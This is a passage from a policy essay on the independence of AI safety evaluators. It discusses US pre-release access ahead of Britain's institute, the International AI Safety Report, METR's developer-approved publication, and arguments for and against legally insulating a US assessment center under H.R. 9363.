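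Britain's institute is useful to outside readers mainly as a source of second opinions on American models. In September 2026 US officials asked companies to let American testers see new models before the institute does. There is a decent case for this, because the American government has the first responsibility for what American companies build, and a model that can break into computer networks is sensitive to share with any foreign government, even a friendly one.

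The effect depends largely on how long the British have to wait. If a company gives the Americans 30 days and releases the model on day 35, the British have five days. A rushed test finds fewer flaws, so a clean result from London would be weaker evidence that the model is safe. If the British got the same version of the model for the same length of time, going second would hardly matter, and they could still find something the Americans had kept quiet about. But the request shows that an American administration can weaken a foreign check on its own assessments without contacting the foreign testers, because the companies control access to the models.

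### Assessors outside government

The *International AI Safety Report* avoids the problem of access by not testing models. About 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, review the published evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. The first edition came out in January 2025 with the backing of some 30 countries, including the United States. The American government declined to back the second, in February 2026, but that didn't stop its publication. Because the experts rely on published evidence, though, they can learn little about a model that nobody outside the developer has seen, or about results that governments keep secret.

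METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, has closer access to the models but gives up some independence to get it. It doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it. Unlike most government testers, METR told its readers about this review.

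Assessors outside government can therefore need clearance too, from a company rather than OMB. An assessor who needs a developer's permission for the next test has the same reason to soften current findings as an official who needs the president's favour. The International AI Safety Report, METR, Britain's institute and CAISI are still useful together, because they don't all depend on the same people. METR or Britain's institute is likely to publish a finding that upsets the White House but not the developers. A finding that upsets the developers has fewer outlets, since three of the four depend on them for access. A legal right of access, like the one in SAFE, would help most with such findings.

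### The case against insulation

Many people think protected experts are the problem. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, written for a legal group that welcomed the ruling, Caruso (2026) described the old FTC as a class of officials "with no meaningful check on their power". This is a legal version of the democratic case for deference, and it is a good argument about people who set policy and punish companies. Rebecca Slaughter, the commissioner Trump fired, gave the opposing view in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), saying that independence lets such bodies decide "on the merits, about the facts".

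Slaughter's argument is more persuasive for a body that only establishes facts than it was for her own agency. H.R. 9363 gives the director no power to make or enforce rules. If the director publishes a frightening score, the president can ignore it, and voters can judge him for that. The objection becomes strong again if Congress attaches automatic consequences to the director's findings, because choosing the threshold that triggers them would then be a policy decision.

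A protected assessor may also lose influence. Officials listen to people they trust and see often, and a president has little reason to seek funding for a center that embarrasses him. H.R. 9363 partly addresses this by giving the director a seat in White House discussions. Another option is for the center to serve Congress, as the Congressional Budget Office does. That office has annoyed presidents of both parties for half a century and survived because Congress finds it useful. An AI center that served Congress would be safe from the president but could face pressure from committee chairmen.

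The hardest objection to answer is that independent bodies have their own biases. People who make a career of testing AI for dangers tend to think it dangerous, and a center whose budget depends on public alarm has an incentive to raise it. Protected agencies also have no obvious check on their bias, whereas elections eventually correct a president's. Publishing methods helps because a developer or a sceptical professor can then repeat the test. Having several assessors also helps if they don't all hire from the same small circle, but at present they largely do.

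Keeping some findings secret need not prevent the law from insulating assessors. H.R. 9363 allows for both classified and unclassified evaluations, and Senator Budd suggested in his letter that the NSA and CAISI work together, which would let secret and open work support each other. The law could require testers to publish the fact that a test took place and its overall result, but not the method of attack. If even that much were too dangerous to publish, it could require them to send the results to the congressional intelligence committees by the same date, so that members of both parties would know about them whatever the president thought of the findings.
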